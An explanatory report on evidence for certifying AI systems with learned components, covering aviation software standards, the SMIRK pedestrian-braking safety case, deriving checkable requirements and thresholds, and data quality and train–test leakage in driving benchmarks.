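# Evidence for the Assurance and Certification of AI Systems: Requirements, Test Results, Proofs and Operating Records

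## What counts as evidence and why learned systems need new kinds

Assuring an AI system means building justified confidence that people can rely on it for a stated use. Certification is an authorised body's formal decision that the system, or the organisation behind it, meets a set of rules. Aviation, the car industry and medicine had methods for both long before machine learning, and they now have to apply those methods to products with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of code written line by line. Some of the older kinds of evidence work just as well for learned components. Developers can still collect other kinds, but these no longer mean much, and a few kinds do not exist for learned components.

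### The basic terms

Take an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera to spot pedestrians, such as SMIRK, a research system whose developers published a safety case for it (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). A requirement states what the brake must do, or must not do, under stated conditions, for instance that it must detect a person on the road ahead at a given distance in daylight. A claim is a statement about the brake that somebody offers evidence for, such as "the brake meets the daylight requirement". Verification checks the brake against its requirements. Validation checks the requirements against the intended use, and it can fail where verification succeeds: a brake may pass every daylight test and still be the wrong product for drivers who mostly meet pedestrians after dark. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation data"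 for something else, the examples on which they tune a model during development.)

Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define evidence more exactly, as a lifecycle artefact together with a verifiable assertion, in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, the US aviation regulator). The artefact is anything that a process, method or tool produces, such as a document, a data set or a log. The assertion is a statement of fact that somebody else can check. Together they must confirm, directly or indirectly, that the product meets its requirements.

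Suppose the brake's developers hand over a test log of 10,000 lines, each with an image number, the network's output and the correct answer (the numbers here are invented). The log alone confirms nothing, because it could come from an older version of the network, from images used in training, or from a collection with no children in it. It becomes evidence once the developers attach a statement such as "version 2.1 found the pedestrian in 9,930 of 10,000 daylight images, none of which appeared in training". A reviewer can then recount the lines, check the version number and compare the image list with the training set.

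Even a true and checkable statement may not be enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes a stress analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing. The computed stresses were favourable. However, the software divides the structure into a mesh of small cells, and Tan had specified before the run that there must be evidence that the result settles as the mesh gets finer. That evidence was insufficient, so the stress criteria did not pass and were referred to an engineer for judgement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), which presents aviation's rules as a model for the documents that govern AI agents, finds that certification practice also distinguishes between whether evidence is present and whether it is adequate.

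The developer produces most of the evidence, someone who did not produce it reviews it, and the certifier decides. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies, proposes a similar split for AI. Developers assemble the safety case, and a government assurance body or an accredited third party checks that it is complete, consistent and authentic before anyone approves the system. The certifier therefore depends heavily on material from the party that wants the certificate, which is one reason aviation's rules specify in such detail who checks whom.

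### The chain of evidence for conventional aircraft software

Those rules are in DO-178C, which has been the main standard for airborne software since 2011 but is not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents it as part of "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the airworthiness regulations, though a company that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, also allows alternatives, provided they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves them.

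The work starts with a safety assessment, which assigns the software a level based on how bad a failure would be, from A, where it could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives apply and which of them need an independent checker. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) count 43 objectives for verification alone in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. One is that the software requirements comply with the system requirements. Whoever wrote the software requirements may confirm this at Levels C and D, but someone else has to at Levels A and B.

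Next, the developers break the system requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. They record the links between these levels in both directions, which engineers call traceability. They can then find requirements that have not been implemented and code that traces back to no requirement. Zietsman points out that this "extraneous" code counts as a finding against the developer even if it works perfectly.

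Testers then derive tests from the requirements, and a reviewer confirms that every requirement has tests. Structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code those tests exercised, is measured only after this review. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), code that the tests never reach indicates a missing requirement or unspecified behaviour.

The level determines how thorough the coverage must be. For example, a line of code might open the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever.

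- At Level C the tests must execute every statement. A single test with both conditions true will do.
- Level B adds that every decision must come out both ways, so there must be a second test in which the reversers stay shut.
- Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which each condition must change the outcome on its own. That takes three tests: both conditions true, only the wheels off the ground, only the lever not pulled.

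Tests derived from requirements show that the software does what the requirements specify. Structural coverage gives some assurance that the software does little else, and this assurance is the hardest to replace.

### Where the chain breaks for a learned component

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output through long sequences of multiplications and additions. A training algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers the network multiplies by, until the outputs match the examples. Dmitriev and colleagues went through DO-178C objective by objective for a network that stops learning before it enters service. They treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, since its arithmetic specifies exactly what the code has to compute. The code can then be traced to the network without difficulty, but the link between the network and the high-level requirements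 is missing, because nobody can say which weights carry out a requirement such as "detect debris on the runway".

Treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C also allows for, would get round this only if the developer could verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider such verification practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

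Structural coverage fails in a different way because it is too easy to achieve. A network's code has hardly any branches, so every run executes nearly all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) reported that ten randomly picked inputs gave 100% code coverage on every network in the experiment but activated at most 34% of the neurons, the network's individual computing units. *DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage as the better measure.

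*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) doubts that measures of this sort help much. Each condition in a conventional program stands for a distinction the programmer intended, but nobody can dictate what a neuron stands for. The stricter MC/DC criterion is trivial for networks built on the smooth tanh function, because they contain no branches. In networks built on ReLU, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones, every neuron is a branch, so full coverage becomes intractable. The objection seems right for certification purposes. A test suite that activates every neuron is more varied than one that does not, but an inactive neuron does not point a reviewer to a missing requirement as an unexecuted line of code does.

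Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a network can meet every objective at Level D. Their reading of the standard holds up, but only because the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply at Level D, where a failure would be minor, so nobody has to examine the broken link. The problem returns at Level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which aims at that level for a network that reads airport signs, lists the traceability of low-level requirements as affected and leaves structural coverage out of its scope as unrepresentative.

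The third difference is in how developers specify the system's behaviour. Nobody can describe in words everything that makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian, so developers use labelled examples. Agogino and colleagues treat data as "instances of the requirements" on the trained model's behaviour. A gap in the examples then amounts to a missing requirement, and a wrong label amounts to a wrong requirement, so engineers must expect the same qualities of data as they do of requirements.

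Traceability can run partly through the data. Agogino and colleagues say that for simple inputs such as airspeed and altitude, developers can readily link the data to the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For images, this remains a known gap. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed linking high-level requirements to the training data, but one of its reviewers, whose comments appear in the appendix, replied that this gives no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. Such a link records what the developers showed the network, but only checks on the finished network can establish what it learned.

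Those checks are mostly tests, and tests on a sample of inputs support statements about rates. A joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, which Zietsman quotes, calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The uncertainty is about what a network will do with images nobody has tried. A network with fixed weights of the kind Dmitriev and colleagues consider can still return the same output for the same image every time, although language models often pick their words partly at random. Agogino and colleagues add that performance figures do not readily translate into safety objectives. For example, an average over 10,000 images can look excellent even when all the misses are images of people in wheelchairs.

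### Kinds of evidence and how to sort them

No single kind of evidence replaces the old chain, so developers of learned components have to combine several kinds, each with its own limits. The limits listed in the table for tests, proofs and operating records largely follow *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically.

| Kind of evidence | What it can support | Where it stops |
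|---|---|---|
| Requirements: specifications, reviews, consistency checks | The developers have stated what the system must do and where, without contradicting themselves | Whether the system does it; needs that nobody wrote down |
| Data records: sources, labels, coverage of the operating domain | The examples fit the intended use, and the test examples stayed out of training | What the network learned from the examples |
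| Test results | Behaviour under the tested conditions; with proper sampling, a limit on the failure rate | Untested conditions; failures too rare for the size of the sample |
| Proofs | A stated property holds for every input in a stated set | Properties nobody formalised; differences between the mathematical model and the built system |
| Process records: plans, version histories, approvals | The team followed the agreed method, and the other evidence belongs to this version | Whether the method led to a good product |
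| Operating records | Behaviour in real use, including situations nobody foresaw | Absent before first use; low exposure or poor reporting can look like safety |

Published classifications divide the evidence differently. Lee and colleagues sort it by source into seven families: empirical (tests and user studies), comparative (benchmarks against people or older systems), model-based (calculated risk estimates), expert-derived, formal methods, operational and field data, and mechanistic (explanations of what happens inside the model). The families overlap on purpose, so a proof about a subsystem can count as both formal and mechanistic. In their review's mapping, about forty studies explicitly use empirical evidence and only six use mechanistic evidence.

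Tan classifies conditions by what entitles an engineer to rely on them. The basis can be a mathematical proof, data with statistical uncertainty (empirical), a recorded decision by someone with the authority to make it (organisational), or an assumption supported but not proved by reviews, tests or a good track record (engineering). Tan calls a condition "discharged" only when it is proved. A condition with any of the other three bases is satisfied with stated evidence.

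Different schemes can therefore classify the same item differently. Lee and colleagues would count a thousand successful trial runs of a program that checks designs as empirical evidence, while Tan would use them to support an engineering assumption that the checker never accepts a bad design. Tan's scheme has a separate kind of evidence that includes signed approvals, which Lee and colleagues classify as operational data. These differences matter little as long as each author says which scheme they are using.

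There is more serious disagreement about whether some kinds of evidence are stronger than others. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, think some are, and they propose two rankings that follow the precedent of evidence hierarchies in medicine. The first ranks evidence about a system's internal workings, from weakest to strongest: simple metrics (I1), process checks (I2), formal analysis (I3) and a combination of methods (I4). The second ranks evidence about behaviour in the world, starting with simulation (E1) and moving up through benchmarks, realistic task trials and tests that also look inside the model to continuous monitoring in use (E5). Tan rejects any common scale, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against adding up different kinds of evidence into a single score.

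Ranking evidence is useful mainly for challenging developers who offer only a benchmark score, and it looks doubtful as a guide for certifiers. Level I3 puts formal proofs on the same level as structural coverage analysis, which ten random images can satisfy for a neural network. Evidence at the top level of the other scale is not available to anyone who has to decide before the first flight. Medical hierarchies can rank studies because the studies mostly address the same question, whether a treatment works. A proof that small changes to an image leave the output unchanged addresses a different question from a year of incident reports, and a certifier may well need both.

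Classifications of evidence do not settle how much is enough, and Agogino and colleagues expressly leave that question open. Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases do not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. For conventional aircraft software, DO-178C gives a working answer by listing the objectives for each level. Its intended counterpart for learned components, ED-324, was still a draft when Tan wrote in 2026.

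## Writing requirements that can be checked

Even careful testing establishes little if the requirement is vague or arbitrary. Developers usually start from the hazards and derive, in several steps, numbers that a tester can check. SMIRK is a good example of this process because its developers published the reasons for their requirements along with the requirements themselves.

### From hazards to numbers

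In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe an emergency braking system for country roads. It exists only in a driving simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car and computes the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image differs too much from the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

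The team identified two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake when there is no pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe, but a driver would have practically no chance of counteracting it.

A single system safety requirement covers both hazards by stating that SMIRK must start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team translated each half into a requirement on the learned component. For "if", the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds. For "only if", it must reject false detections on input that does not resemble the training data. Read literally, the second requirement omits false alarms on familiar input, such as a shadow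 on an ordinary stretch of road, but a numerical limit on all false detections covers them.

These requirements apply only within SMIRK's operating domain, which the team kept very small so they could finish a complete safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear weather, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Under four robustness requirements, the component must perform as required in every situation the car may meet in this domain, and must identify pedestrians in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. Six performance requirements set numerical thresholds.

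### Where the numbers come from

Borg and colleagues adapted most of the requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), which sets requirements for a self-driving car approaching a crossing. They took the 93% accuracy figure from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), which explains how to build a safety case for a learned component.

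| What the requirement limits | Threshold | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% within 80 m | Example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% within 50 m | Inspired by earlier research |
| False detections | At most one per 1,000 images within 80 m | Inspired by earlier research |
| Misses over five consecutive images | At most one miss in 99% of sequences, within 80 m | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
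| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm within 80 m | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Speed | At least 10 images per second | A faster reaction would barely shorten the braking distance |

The thresholds fit the hazard analysis in one respect, since the limit is much stricter for false detections, which a driver cannot correct, than for misses, which a driver can. But the rationale does not include a reason for setting the limit on misses at 7% rather than 2% or 12%. The team confirmed in a feasibility analysis, and later in system tests, that SMIRK could reach the 93% threshold, but this does not show that 93% is safe enough.

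Gauerhof and colleagues give reasons for their numbers, so readers can check them. They chose a distance of 50 metres because they calculated that a car braking comfortably from 60 km/h, losing about 20 km/h every second, needs around that distance to stop. It actually needs about 25 metres, since it takes three seconds to stop and averages 30 km/h on the way. Their figure is on the safe side, and they may have reached it by multiplying the initial speed by three seconds or by including an unstated margin for the system to react.

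Their limit on misses is harder to transfer to another car. They accept one missed frame in five because the next component in their system ignores changes that last a single frame. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five frames last a sixth of a second, in which a car at 60 km/h moves less than three metres. At SMIRK's 10 images a second, five frames last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h moves almost ten metres. SMIRK's anomaly detector also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If it wrongly rejects a pedestrian in one image, SMIRK will not brake for that pedestrian from then on, so the reason for tolerating a single miss does not apply to these misses.

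Thresholds also need checking against each other. The limits of four seconds and 80 metres nearly coincide, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. But a pedestrian who runs towards the car at almost 15 km/h is four seconds away at about 94 metres, where none of the numerical limits apply. The limits on misses also overlap. If a component misses 7% of pedestrians in each image and the misses are independent, about 4.2% of five-image sequences will contain two or more misses. The sequence requirement allows 1%, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 3.3% per image, so a component that only just met the 7% limit would fail the sequence requirement over the same range of distances.

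Misses are not independent in practice, which matters more than the exact miss rate. SMIRK has up to 40 images in which to detect a pedestrian during those four seconds. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would make the chance of missing a pedestrian in five consecutive images less than two in a million. But a 7% miss rate could also mean that SMIRK never detects 7% of pedestrians, perhaps small children in dark clothes, and never brakes for them.

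### Deriving a threshold from tolerable risk

A proper derivation starts with the tolerable rate of serious failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is one pedestrian collision per 10 million hours of driving, counting only collisions in which neither the driver nor the emergency brake reacts. If a collision becomes imminent once every 10,000 hours and the driver fails to brake in one case out of ten, the car needs the emergency brake once every 100,000 hours, and the brake may fail in at most 1% of those cases. Failures of the radar, the recognition component and the brakes themselves must together stay within that 1%. To convert a failure rate per encounter into a miss rate per image, the developers must also know how misses cluster. The rationales for SMIRK's thresholds contain no such numbers, which is acceptable for a demonstrator in a simulator but would not be for a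 product.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt such a derivation for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. They begin by limiting how often the car may leave the safe area to 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in 100 million hours. They allocate 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour of this to one kind of perception failure, an error of more than 0.66 metres in the car's sideways position that lasts for more than 143 consecutive frames. The probability that the network for detecting lane markings fails throughout 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

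To convert that limit into an error rate per frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors make further errors more likely, with a growth factor of 1.05. This gives an error rate below 2.7%, or an accuracy of at least 97.3%. The figure follows if the first frame fails with probability p, the next with 1.05p, the third with 1.05²p and so on, and the product of all 143 terms must stay below the limit. The result depends almost entirely on the growth factor. If errors were independent (a factor of 1), the network could get 86% of frames wrong and still meet the limit. The value of 1.05 is an assumption, and only measurements of how errors cluster on real roads could confirm it.

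They then lower the required accuracy to 88.9%, saying they must balance it against other protections in the system and the results of offline validation. They do not quantify these protections, so the derivation of the final number from 10⁻⁸ has a gap here. The limits on missed and false markings (the network must find 91% of real markings, and 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real) are still based on the stricter 2.7%. This is still better than borrowing a number, because a reviewer can see where a judgement replaced a calculation and ask for the missing data. Shahbeigi and colleagues also warn that no error rate protects against systematic failures, where a particular input goes wrong every time, so developers have to find and remove them.

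An alternative is to require that the component does no worse than people on the same images. Developers would show people images that become gradually harder, for example with more and more fog, and note the point at which they stop recognising the pedestrian. The component must then recognise the pedestrian up to the same point. This requirement needs no accident statistics or tolerable failure rate, but without them it cannot show that the remaining risk is tolerable. People who study still images are also not driving, and an automatic brake that misses the pedestrian in the same fog as they do does not help an attentive driver who cannot see the pedestrian either. The comparison seems more useful as a minimum, in addition to a limit derived from risk.

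### Checking a whole set of requirements

Even well-founded numbers can end up in a bad specification. Agogino and colleagues list five properties that a formal specification should have:

- **Complete:** it covers all necessary behaviour.
- **Correct:** each requirement means what the developers intended.
- **Consistent:** the system can meet all the requirements together for at least some inputs.
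- **Realizable:** the system can meet them all for every input that the environment may supply.
- **Verifiable:** the wording is unambiguous enough for somebody to check.

Requirements can be consistent without being realizable. Suppose a brake must be on whenever a pedestrian is close ahead and off whenever a lorry is close behind. These requirements are consistent because the brake can satisfy both on most occasions, but they are not realizable because a pedestrian and a lorry may be present at the same time. They would be realizable in SMIRK's operating domain, which has no other traffic, but not if the domain were extended to ordinary roads.

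NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) can find such conflicts automatically. Engineers write their requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with fixed places for the scope, condition, component, timing and response, and more recently for a probability. An invented requirement for SMIRK is "Whenever pedestrianConfirmed the BrakeManager shall within 0.1 seconds satisfy brakeOn". FRET translates this into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for what must be true at which time. It can then check whether a set of requirements is realizable, meaning that some system could satisfy all of them whatever inputs it receives. If not, FRET shows the smallest groups of requirements that conflict and a sequence of events that leads to the conflict. In 2024 this check did not yet work for requirements with probabilities, so it would not have helped with SMIRK's 7% or 93%. The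 check is better suited to the hand-written logic around the network.

A formal requirement can also be clear but wrong. Agogino and colleagues give an example, apparently by accident. Their plain-English requirement says that the probability of an aircraft turning more than 35 degrees off its heading must be extremely low. Their FRETISH version instead limits to 0.002 the probability that the error is ever 35 degrees *or less*, so an aircraft would comply only if it almost never came within 35 degrees of its heading. FRET helps users catch such mistakes by explaining each requirement in words and diagrams, and by letting them change the inputs in a simulation to see when the requirement holds, but someone still has to notice that the result is not what they wanted.

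Human reviewers therefore have to do most of the checking for completeness and correctness. The SMIRK team held two Fagan inspections, which are formal document reviews, one on the requirements and one on the data specification. Each reviewer received a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise, and went through the document alone. Two weeks later everyone met to compare findings. The lead authors then revised the document, and the reviewers who had raised a problem checked that the revision solved it. The team added two of the robustness requirements, on the size and appearance of pedestrians, as a result of this process.

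The team also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained unfound, a technique biologists use to count animals. For instance, if one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. It will be too low if some problems are so subtle that everyone tends to miss them.

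Other problems appear only when two documents are compared. SMIRK's requirement on consecutive images allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the tables of test results use a limit of 3%. The figure in the final tests was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

### Repairing a requirement

SMIRK's accuracy requirement is of little use to a certifier because it has three plausible readings. The component must "identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93% when they are within 80 m". Accuracy normally means the share of all answers that are right, including correct answers that nothing is there. Borg and colleagues point out that this makes no sense for an object detector, since almost every part of every image contains no pedestrian. They instead test the requirement as a "true positive rate", which normally means the share of pedestrians that the component finds.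 However, they divide the number of pedestrians found by the number of all images within 80 metres, including images of cubes and pyramids without pedestrians. Even a perfect detector would score only about 96.3% on this measure. The mistake does no harm to safety here because it makes SMIRK look worse than it is.

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template with separate places for the context, condition, metric, acceptance criterion, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence. Along those lines, a repaired version might be:

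> In clear daylight on a single-lane rural road, when the radar reports an object less than four seconds away and the object is an upright pedestrian within 80 metres, the component shall draw a box around the pedestrian. The overlap between this box and the correct box shall be at least half of the total area the two cover. The component shall achieve this in at least 93% of images that contain a pedestrian, separately for men, women and children and for each 10-metre band of distance. The developers shall show this with 95% confidence on images they did not use in development.

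With the revised requirement, two testers using the same images should get the same answer, and good results for adults can no longer make up for bad results for children. The revision does not justify the 93% figure, however, and the metric still counts a badly fitting box as an error even when braking would have been the right reaction. The specification therefore also needs requirements for the braking itself, which testers check on the complete system.

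The robustness requirement to perform "in all situations" within the operating domain needs a similar change, because nobody can test all situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into partial domains, such as sunshine and rain, and attaching performance requirements to each. The developers add partial domains until they cover everything that could affect the network, and record what they left out as irrelevant. A reviewer can then challenge a specific omission, such as road surface or air temperature.

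### When nobody can write a complete specification

Engineers use machine learning mainly for tasks they cannot fully specify, such as recognising a pedestrian, so it seems that the requirements on a learned component will always be incomplete and that meeting them proves little.

Testers can count missed pedestrians without defining a pedestrian, although the objection is correct about definitions. They need a person or a simulator to label the images, and the requirement can refer to those labels. The resulting requirement on rates can be checked, but it is only as good as the labels and does not specify in advance what the network must do with each possible image.

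Developers can also specify some of the behaviour exactly and leave the rest open. Agogino and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs an angle, which must stay between −90 and +90 degrees and should not fluctuate from one moment to the next. Such partial specifications rule out absurd behaviour and are often simple enough for a tool to check. They do not help much with the difficult part of the task, because a network that never reported a pedestrian could still meet a requirement for stable output.

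For the data, Gauerhof and colleagues required images with a "sufficient range" of distances. Borg and colleagues deliberately dropped the word "sufficient" and specified pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. A reviewer can check whether a data set meets this requirement, but the check shows only what went into training and testing.

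Limiting the damage a wrong output can do also helps. In SMIRK, a false detection has no effect unless the radar also detects an object on a collision course, and developers can specify the radar logic and the hand-written rules completely. The anomaly detector is a weaker safeguard because it is also a learned component, and nobody can say exactly what it means for an image to "resemble the training data". The detector compresses each image, reconstructs it and rejects it if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The developers switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

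Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, accept that a complete specification in advance is unrealistic and propose using failures to improve it. They separate what stakeholders want, what they assume about the environment, and what the system does. A failure in simulation means that at least one of these has to change. Their example is another pedestrian brake, whose first version consistently failed to detect children. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians reduced the collision rate in the failed scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather. Separately, they changed the braking logic so that the car began to brake gently at 30% detection confidence and fully above 85%. With this change, it hit a child in 2 of 25 runs. They also revised the requirements to include explicit limits on visibility, reaction time and confidence.

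The experiments are small, with five runs per type of pedestrian in fog, but they show that testing can reveal a missing requirement. One risk of the method is that a developer can excuse a failure by redrawing the operating domain afterwards, for example to exclude fog. Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog as a reason to limit the domain and moderate fog as a failure, which seems reasonable. On a real road, however, such a limit protects pedestrians only if something prevents drivers from relying on the brake outside the domain.

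### Requirements that fall behind the system

Frequent changes also create work that teams tend to postpone. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception for cars. It uses "requirements debt" for incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that build up and make later development harder. For instance, developers retrain a network but leave the old accuracy threshold in the specification, which then no longer describes the product. A new camera changes the resolution and range that other requirements depend on. If software updates come faster than the team can verify them, unchecked requirements accumulate. One engineering manager reported that countries are starting to fine-tune the Euro NCAP safety tests, so manufacturers have to maintain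 several versions of the same requirements.

One machine-learning engineer described the main performance requirement as making sure that any regression is justified by a possibly more important improvement elsewhere. This rule is sensible for improving a product, but it fits poorly with fixed safety limits. If a requirement sets separate limits for adults and children, better detection of adults could not justify missing more children.

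Saeeda and Abraham attribute the debt mainly to AI development moving faster than the processes for updating requirements, and less to negligence. Their sixteen interviews can show how the debt arises, but not how common it is or how often it leads to accidents. They suggest keeping a debt register that lists requirements still needing re-validation and known gaps in compliance. A register for SMIRK would include the limit on consecutive misses, which is 1% in the specification but 3% in the test results.

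## Choosing the data and the test cases

A detector that finds 93% of the pedestrians in one set of images may find far fewer in another. If the test images show only adults in good light, or closely resemble the training images, the score will be too high. Developers therefore need evidence about their training and test data as well as about the network.

### What makes data fit for use

The definitions below follow Agogino and colleagues. The last column lists documents that a reviewer could ask for.

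| Property | Meaning | Record that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Each example fits the intended use and the operating domain | Collection log with sensor, mounting position, place and time |
| Complete | The examples cover the valid combinations of everything that varies in the operating domain | Table of counts for each combination |
| Representative | Characteristics occur in the same proportions as in the operating domain | Comparison with traffic or accident statistics |
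| Accurate | Measured values and labels are close to the truth | Labelling instructions and the results of relabelling a sample |
| Balanced | Each class occurs about equally often | Counts per class, for each part of the data |
| Separate | Test examples are independent of training examples | Rule for splitting the data, search for duplicates, log of who had access |

Completeness is the hardest property to check, because somebody must first list everything that can vary. Agogino and colleagues mention the coverage ratio, which is the share of the data that lies inside the operating domain. Taken literally, this measures relevance rather than completeness, since 10,000 images of the same man at the same distance would score 100%. They also describe a check based on a formal requirement, such as "if the object is a pedestrian and within 80 metres, report it". The data must contain an example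 of every way to satisfy the requirement: a pedestrian at 50 metres whom the network should report, a cone at 50 metres, and a pedestrian at 90 metres. This check finds missing categories, but only those that the requirement mentions.

Balance and representativeness can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network misses 1% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users, and that one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair. The network would miss 10.5% of pedestrians in a balanced test set but about 1.2% in use. Agogino and colleagues accept the bias of a balanced set in training, where it keeps the network from neglecting the rare class. For testing, the developers should report the two groups separately, because neither average shows that the network misses one wheelchair user in five.

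### SMIRK's data

Borg and colleagues could control most of these properties because they generated their images in a simulator. Each of eight pedestrian figures walks 616 scripted routes, which makes 4,928 scenarios. On 560 of the routes the figure crosses the road, with the routes varying across four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. On the other 56 it walks along the road, towards the car or away from it. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which the car should not brake for. Automated checks compare new images with the expected distances, positions and colours, so they would flag a batch of night-time images.

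The simulator also supplies the labels, but even exact labels can be misleading. In one image, a single pixel of the pedestrian was probably visible below an arm, which made the labelled box so much larger that the network's sensible box counted as an error.

To check whether the data were representative, the team compared them with Swedish statistics on pedestrians hit by vehicles. Men make up 50% of the data, women 37.5% and children 12.5%. In deadly accidents, the shares are 57%, 31% and 12%; the team deliberately raised the share of women. Whether the data look representative depends on which accidents they are compared with, since people under 20 account for 27% of all such accidents but only 12% of the deadly ones.

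These shares describe the complete data set, but the team split it by human figure. The development data contain two men and a woman, so the network's training included no children. The verification data, which the team kept for the final test, contain a woman, a boy and a male road worker. The comparison with Swedish statistics is therefore weak evidence of balance, but the split makes the test demanding because the network has to recognise people who were not in its training data.

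It also exposed a weakness in the anomaly detector. When the team switched the detector on, the number of images with a missed road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 69,000. For the woman, it rose only from 74 to 87. The earlier internal test, on a casually dressed woman and a man in business-casual clothes, had not revealed the problem, as misses rose only from 191 to 212. The detector probably flagged the worker's outfit as an anomaly because it was too unlike the clothes in the training images. Mixing all eight figures across the data sets might well have hidden the problem in the test results, but it would have remained for other unfamiliar clothes.

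### How leakage inflates results

Leakage occurs when training gives a network information that it would not normally have in use. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes two forms in driving data. Nearly identical frames from one recording can end up in both the training and test sets, or both sets can contain recordings from the same streets. At SMIRK's ten images a second, a pedestrian walking at one metre per second moves only ten centimetres between frames. The SMIRK team therefore kept all frames from each video together when they divided the development data.

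Some validation sets contain exact copies of training images. In the AICrowd data set, 56,368 of the 60,317 validation images (93%) were also in the training set, according to *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023). Some methods reproduced wrong labels from the training set, a clear sign of memorisation.

It can be hard to notice that training and test data come from the same locations. Researchers use nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving sequences from Boston and Singapore, to train networks that map the road from a car's sensor data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reported that about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples lie within five metres of a training sample, because the cars drove the same streets repeatedly. When the data was split by location instead, the best camera-based method's score fell from 72.7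 to 26.2 out of 100. One network trained on the old split had drawn road edges that no camera could see. Adding training frames from the same drives raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the old split, but by no more than 0.7 on the new one.

Leakage may not explain the whole fall of 46.5 points, because the two versions of the network were also tested on different scenes. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) avoided this problem in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, a study of NAVSIM. NAVSIM is a benchmark for networks that plan a car's path directly from sensor data, and 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. The researchers trained each network once on the original split and once on a split by location, then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on.

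| Network | Score after training on the original split | Score after training on the split by location | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Control without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

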